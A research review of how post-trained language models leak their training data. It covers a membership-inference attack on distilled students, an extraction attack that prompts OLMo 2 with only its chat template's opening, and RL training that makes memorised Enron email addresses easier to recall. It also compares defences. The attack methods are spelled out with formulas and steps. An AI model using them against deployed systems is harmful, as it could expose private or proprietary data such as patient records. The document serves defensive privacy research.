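On-policy distillation can test whether a model trained only on its own samples reveals little about the data behind the feedback. In this method, a teacher model gives the student feedback on each token of the student's own samples. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher also has the reference answer. The student never trains on the text of that answer, but the answer influences the feedback on every token.

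Lu and colleagues trained five small models on each of three subjects, mathematics, medical questions and programming, to produce 15 students. For each student, they tried to distinguish 512 training records from 512 others. The usual attack, which measures the student's loss on the reference answer, gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. A tester who used only this attack would have concluded that the students leaked almost nothing about their training records.

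Their own attack samples eight new responses from the student and compares the probability of each token with its probability under eight reference models, which had the same kind of training without the records under test. For each token, the gap is

d = log P(student) − highest log P among the reference models

The attack averages the gaps across tokens after multiplying the negative ones by 0.04. If four tokens have gaps of +0.5, −1.0, −0.5 and −0.5, the score is (0.5 − 0.04 × 2.0)/4 = 0.105. An ordinary average would be −0.375, which would obscure the one token on which the student exceeded every reference model. In one mathematics experiment, only 7.08% of tokens had a positive gap, but about 83% of those with gaps in the highest range came from training records.

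The attack reached an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. Much of the improvement came from examining newly sampled responses instead of the reference answer. When Lu and colleagues applied the earlier attacks to the same sampled responses, the strongest reached 0.826. Training repeated the data much less than in the tests of DIBA. The batch sizes and step counts imply at most about four to eight passes over each student's data.

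These results show that training a model on its own samples is not enough to prevent leakage. RLVR may leak less, because a checker's verdict carries far less information than a teacher's feedback on every token. Training a student with a teacher that lacks the reference answer would separate the effect of sampling from that of the detailed feedback, but the study did not include this comparison.

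In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student, frozen before training and given access to the reference answers. The attack's AUROC rose from 0.594 after 25 steps to 0.699 after 100, so training left detectable traces even without a stronger model to imitate. With a larger teacher, the AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.877. The students trained on different samples of problems, so the comparison between teachers is not exact.

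### Low recall does not mean low detectability

A failed attack on reference answers is weak evidence that a model does not leak its training data. In the distillation study, such attacks performed close to chance even on student models where another attack worked well. DIBA also performed poorly on those students, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.62, although it had worked on models trained with RLVR. Each attack is designed to detect the kind of change that a particular training signal produces, so the failure of one does not prove that the training data is private.

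Detecting that a text was used in training is in one respect easier than getting the model to recall it, because the attacker already has the text. A hospital's model might never reproduce a patient's case, yet someone who has the record might still be able to work out that the hospital used it for training. Conversely, a model may recite a question from its pretraining data that played no part in its reinforcement learning.

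When Liu and colleagues had another language model paraphrase a model's responses while keeping the final answers, DIBA's AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.668 for the smaller DAPO model. Paraphrasing hides evidence in the published text but doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't protect against someone who has the model. Stronger KL penalties during training had little effect on detection, except in a run where they also prevented the model from learning much.

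Lu and colleagues obtained stronger protection by limiting each record's influence on the gradient and adding random noise during LoRA training. This reduced their attack to chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. It also cut the gain on AIME problems from 5.0 to 1.7 percentage points and nearly eliminated the gains in medicine and programming. Limiting each record's influence should also restrict verbatim recall, but Lu and colleagues tested only whether an attacker could identify training records. Barbero and colleagues measured extraction from Open-Reasoner-Zero without testing how well an attacker could identify its training questions. A study that measured both on one model, with unseen questions as a control, would show how reliably an attacker can identify training questions that the model rarely reproduces.

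## How much alignment data leaks from a finished model

Open-Reasoner-Zero could reproduce some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues ran a much larger extraction on OLMo 2, whose post-training examples come mostly from SFT. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the models and their training data, so researchers can compare the models' output with the data.

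In their attack, Barbero and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model only the opening of its chat template, which consists of an end-of-text marker, a marker for the user's turn and a line break (Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT*). The model typically continued with a user's question, often followed by an answer. The researchers collected a million of these texts and used embeddings to find the closest match for each among the roughly 939,000 SFT examples.

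In a test on 100,000 generated texts, string matching detected a negligible share with an edit similarity above 0.9 to any training example. Semantic matching at the 0.95 cut-off detected at least ten times as much, which Barbero and colleagues call a conservative estimate. They show the scores as histograms without stating either rate, and ten times a negligible rate may still be a small share of what the model writes.

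Some of the gap between string and semantic matching comes from comparing whole examples. In one case, the model wrote a question about a bank loan followed by the bare answer, 15000. The training example has nearly the same question, followed by five options and a line of working. The two texts have an edit similarity of only 0.43, but the questions alone would score about 0.87, just below the cut-off. Pappu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the target with every stretch of output of the same length. A similar search on OLMo 2 would probably have narrowed the gap.

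The examples that Barbero and colleagues print give a sense of what the semantic scores mean:

| Score | Generated text | Closest SFT example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of saris after two discounts, with a wrong answer | Same question, with the right answer |
| 0.97 | Round four numbers to the nearest power of 2 | Nearly the same instructions, with different numbers |
| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza with 16 slices, if 4 are left | Same problem with 24 slices and 8 left |
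| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week, with a mileage fee | Cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | Number of days between the start and end of a class project | Hours a professor needs to review class projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |

In a sample of 1,000 texts generated with the template, the average score of the best match was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when the model received only the end-of-text marker. The template therefore makes the output more similar to the post-training data, but an average text is only about as close to its best match as the two car rental problems are to each other.

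### Masking in OLMo 2's fine-tuning

This attack makes the model write a user's message. If Ai2 masked the prompts, SFT never directly trained the model to do that. Barbero and colleagues appear to assume masking, but they do not cite OLMo 2's code or settings to confirm it.

Ai2 probably masked the prompts when fine-tuning OLMo 2, though this is an inference from related work. OLMo 2's post-training follows the Tulu 3 recipe. *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which introduced the first Tulu models, masks every user turn, and its code is in Open Instruct, the repository that Ai2 also used for OLMo 2. The repository's guide, Ai2's *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*, gives the commands for reproducing OLMo 2's SFT and names the function that prepares the conversations, but does not mention a mask.

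One of the printed outputs is also consistent with masked training, though it is only one example. When the 13B model generated the question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, it went on to the answer and explanation without writing the marker that opens the assistant's turn. SFT on every token would have taught the model to put that marker after a question. Under the masking rule in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the loss starts only after the marker, so the model would not have learned to write it.

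Even if Ai2 masked the prompts in SFT, the model may have learned similar text earlier. Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 2 went through mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data. That mixture included the GSM8K training problems, FLAN (a large collection of language tasks written as instructions), and about 230 million tokens of mathematics problems and solutions that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of invented personas. The SFT data also contains problems made by this persona method. Mid-training normally applies the loss to every token, so the model could have learned to write such problems at that stage.

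Barbero and colleagues found that SFT examples were much more likely to be memorised if the pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones. The OLMo 2 extraction is therefore weak evidence that prompts leak despite masking. Furukawa and Oprea's experiment tests this better, because their models differed only in the mask.

### Memory or a well-learned distribution

A model trained on 939,000 examples should be able to write new ones of the same kind. Barbero and colleagues accept this, but argue that the generated texts are far closer to the training data than one would expect. They do not measure how close the texts would be if the model had not memorised particular examples.

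Some of the matches clearly involve memory. In the example about saris, the model generates a question about the price of "sarees listed for Rs.400 after successive discount". The training question has the same numbers and broken grammar. A model that had only learned what discount problems look like would be very unlikely to generate that sentence.

Other matches are much less specific. In one, which scored 0.95, the model wrote five equations to solve, with stock phrases such as "Teacher asked me this". The training example has similar phrases but different equations. The model had learned the template, and any new set of equations written in it might score about as high. Barbero and colleagues intend to count such cases, since a competitor may want the template as much as the numbers. But a template learned from hundreds of examples doesn't show that the model remembers any one of them.

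As a control that needs no further training, a tester could find each SFT example's closest neighbour among the other SFT examples. If 5% of the examples had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.95 or above, a model that had learned the distribution perfectly but memorised nothing would also produce matches about 5% of the time. Only a higher rate would be evidence of memorisation. This baseline could be high in a dataset with many versions of the same problem.

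A stronger test would train a model on a random half of the SFT data and search both halves for matches. Similar questions would be equally common in each half, so any extra matches in the half used for training would be due to SFT. The test would also remove the effect of mid-training, which would be the same for both halves.

Barbero and colleagues also reversed the search to find the closest generated text for each SFT example. Coverage was very uneven. Examples seemed more likely to be memorised if earlier training data contained related text or if the same problem appeared in several versions. Both kinds of example also have more ways to match by chance, so the missing control matters here too.

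With a dataset of this size, a model that only recited SFT examples, chosen at random each time, would still miss about 34% of them in a million samples. An example without a close match may therefore be one the model memorised but did not happen to generate.

### What the extracted data is worth

A competitor may not care whether extracted text is a copy or a good imitation, as long as it can train a model. Barbero and colleagues tested whether it can by running SFT on OLMo 2 7B twice, once with the original data and once with about 930,000 extracted examples that they had filtered and processed with Gemini 2.5. The extracted examples were shorter and totalled about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original data.

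| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| PopQA (facts about less common subjects) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DROP (questions about passages) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
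| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The model trained on extracted data averaged 49.7% over the eight benchmarks, against 50.9% for the model trained on the original data. Without IFEval, it averaged slightly higher, at 49.6% against 48.7%. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact constraints, such as a required format or length. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the extracted data had too few examples of this skill.

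These results overstate how much the extracted text contributed, because the base model had already learned a great deal. Ai2 tested six candidate mid-training mixtures, and with three of them the 7B model scored between 74% and 77% on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions before any post-training. The score of 78.5% after SFT is not far above that, though the prompting may have differed. The comparison needs a third model, either without SFT or with SFT on an unrelated public dataset. Instruction following probably depends more on post-training than school mathematics does, and the extracted data did worst on it.

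Gemini 2.5 may also have contributed to the results. In the sari example, the generated text gives 338 as the answer and then works out 400 × 0.90 × 0.95 as 324 instead of 342. A semantic score of 0.98 does not reveal this mistake. If the filter removed many such examples, some of the dataset's quality came from Gemini rather than OLMo 2's memory.

The reinforcement learning experiment had a similar design. Barbero and colleagues first trained a Qwen2.5 7B base model on 57,000 problems from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They sampled 100,000 texts from the trained model, used Gemini 2.5 to remove invalid, incomplete or incorrect ones, and picked 57,000 of the rest at random. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model by reinforcement learning on this set alone, and it recovered most of the first trained model's performance on four mathematics benchmarks.

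An attacker can obtain a reinforcement learning dataset cheaply this way. At least 57% of the samples passed the filter, and each of these contained a question and an answer that a checker could use. Again, the experiment did not include a comparison with 57,000 ordinary mathematics problems from another source. If those had worked equally well, the experiment would show that such data is easy to replace, which threatens the owner's advantage in a different way from the theft of particularly good problems.

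### Leakage through distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If those outputs reproduce the teacher's training data, the student trains on that data too. Barbero and colleagues therefore describe distillation as an indirect way of training on the teacher's original dataset.

How much alignment data passes from teacher to student depends on who writes the prompts. In ordinary distillation, the student's developer writes the prompts and collects the teacher's answers. This mainly risks exposing the teacher's SFT responses, because the loss trained the teacher to reproduce them. The template attack makes the teacher write the prompts as well, so it can expose both the prompt and the response of a training example. In either case, the data can pass to the student without its developer knowing which outputs are copies.

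The retraining experiments measured the student's skills but not its recall. To show that distillation passes on particular training examples, a tester would have to extract text from the student and compare it with the teacher's original data. Some wording would presumably be lost at each step, particularly if the teacher had produced only approximate copies. Lu and colleagues found traces of training records after on-policy distillation, but their teachers had direct access to the reference answers.

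Leakage could also pass through more than two models. Ai2 notes that OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes outputs from other developers' models and is subject to Google's terms for Gemma. If one of those models reproduced part of its own training data, that text could now be in OLMo 2's SFT set, and extracting data from OLMo 2 could spread it further, even if nobody intended to copy the original dataset.

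The template attack is easiest on open models, because whoever runs the model controls the exact input. Providers of closed models normally add the template themselves, so a customer cannot simply submit only its opening. Barbero and colleagues say that an attacker would have to imitate the template's special markers, which earlier work suggests may be possible. They also print outputs from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that look like post-training examples, including a programmer's question about a Python error. Nobody can check whether these are copies without Qwen's training data.

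### When later training makes old memories easier to extract

Later training can change how much memorised text a model leaks. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested whether reinforcement learning on harmless questions makes a model more likely to reveal email addresses it memorised earlier. The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails.

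They selected 200 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out any address that could be derived from the name using one of six common patterns, such as firstname.lastname. They then trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,052 short factual questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 if the response contained the right answer and 0.1 for any other non-empty response. Before and after training, they asked each model for the 200 addresses in several wordings and allowed ten attempts. They also asked it to list any Enron addresses it knew.

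| Model | Correct addresses out of 200, before | After | Real addresses listed freely, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, verbatim recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370. The training questions contained no email addresses, so reinforcement learning must have either made addresses easier to retrieve from memory or improved the model's guesses.

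Several checks suggest that the models recalled the addresses from memory. Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 Enron employees with addresses that did not occur in the corpus, and recall of these addresses stayed at zero throughout training. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, 82.0% were real before training and 82.2% after. Its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, so it did not simply become more willing to answer. The evidence from the two Qwen models is less clear, because their refusal rates each fell by 5 to 6 percentage points.

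The control for guessing could be stronger. The invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, which is very hard to guess. Some of the real addresses may follow less common but regular patterns, which a model could guess more easily. The reported figures also come from each model's best checkpoint, which favours high recall. That could matter for Qwen3-8B, where the difference is nine addresses, but it is unlikely to explain the 43 additional addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1.

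The "harmless facts" training task was also somewhat similar to the test. One of its questions asks for a named person's date of birth. Training on such questions rewards a model for retrieving rare facts about people, and an email address is another such fact. Mathematics training might not have the same effect, but Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test it.

The researchers also did not test SFT on the same questions, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning is especially likely to make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. They cite related work in which ordinary fine-tuning on plot summaries enabled models to recite books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data. Both results are consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that training can change how readily a model expresses stored information without adding much to what it stores.

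The emails were pretraining data, and nobody has yet shown the same increase for SFT demonstrations. In the code-completion study, a later stage of reinforcement learning reduced recall of SFT examples. The two studies differ in their rewards, models and KL penalties, so either result could apply to a given pipeline. A developer who tests for leakage only after SFT may therefore misjudge how much the released model leaks.

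### Protecting each kind of data

The risk depends mainly on whether the loss covers the text and on how much information about it reaches the model by other routes.

| Data | Evidence of leakage | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used as SFT responses | High recall in the code-completion study; close semantic matches from OLMo 2 | Remove secrets and near-copies before training |
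| SFT prompts | Lower extraction with a mask, but above the untuned model's rate | Mask the prompts and check for copies in responses |
| Preference pairs in direct preference learning | IPO recalled full examples about as often as SFT, but very few planted paths | Train a reward model on the pairs instead |
| Reward-model data | Under 1% recall by the language model | Keep the reward model private |
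| Reinforcement learning prompts | Some verbatim recall; detectable changes in behaviour | Remove copies from earlier stages and limit passes |
| Hidden reference answers | Chance-level attacks on full solutions when the reward depends only on the final answer | Avoid rewards or teachers that reveal the wording |

Masking helps reduce leakage only of SFT prompts. The demonstrations have to stay in the loss for SFT to work, and masking the prompts can increase recall of the demonstrations.

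Moving preference data into a reward model keeps its wording out of the language model, but the reward model can still memorise it. In the code-completion study, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to paths it had trained on, so anyone with access to it could use the scores to test whether a text was in its data. Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's reward models alongside its language models, which is valuable for research but would undo the protection if the preferences were confidential. Demonstrations are harder to move, because a reward model can only score responses and the language model has to find good ones itself.

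Deduplication has to cover all stages of training. OLMo 2 trained on original GSM8K problems, versions with changed numbers and rewritten versions during mid-training, and some of its models trained on the original problems again in RLVR. Searching only the RLVR dataset for duplicates would miss all the earlier copies, and a search for exact duplicates would also miss the versions with changed numbers. Barbero and colleagues cite work in which heavily modified copies of a passage still contributed to memorisation of the original. Removing every variant has a drawback, though, because models also learn to solve problems by practising on many similar ones.

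Differentially private training, which Lu and colleagues used for their student models, limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise. With a privacy budget of ε, it guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is about 7 at ε = 2 and about 400 at ε = 6, which is a weak guarantee on its own. The guarantee also applies to one training example at a time, so a patient who appears in ten letters gets less protection than one who appears in a single letter.

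Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with other defences on their hospital discharge letters. They report that even the best methods reduced direct recall of names by only about 40%. That figure comes from the 1-billion-parameter model, which averaged 27.3 hits under differential privacy and 45.6 after ordinary SFT. It is probably too high, because the SFT average includes one unusual run with 91 hits. Without that run, SFT averages about 34 hits and the reduction is about 20%. The number of different names recalled hardly changed, at 13 with differential privacy and 14 without.

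The defences had very different effects on the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Score on follow-up plans | Hits in 32 samples per passage | Hits when given the first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 478 | 83 |
| SFT | 0.739 | 226 | 48 |
| SFT with differential privacy | 0.715 | 264 | 50 |
| SFT, then unlearning | 0.635 | 202 | 51 |
| SFT, then direct preference learning | 0.701 | 14 | 3 |

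The unlearning method trains the model to give selected names a lower probability. For direct preference learning, Szep and colleagues built pairs in which the rejected response contained the original names and the preferred response had them blanked out.

This test is a poor measure of the benefit of differential privacy, which looks ineffective here. Most of the untuned model's hits were presumably guesses, which differential privacy is not meant to prevent. An attack that compares letters inside and outside the training set, like the one by Lu and colleagues, measures the benefit of differential privacy more directly.

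Direct preference learning reduced the hits far below the untuned model's count. Forgetting the letters could not do that by itself, so the model must have become less likely to write names at all. That is useful in a hospital system that doesn't need to write names, but the ones the model learned may still be in its weights. If so, later training could make them easier to extract again, as happened with the Enron addresses, and the developer would need to repeat the extraction test after each further round.
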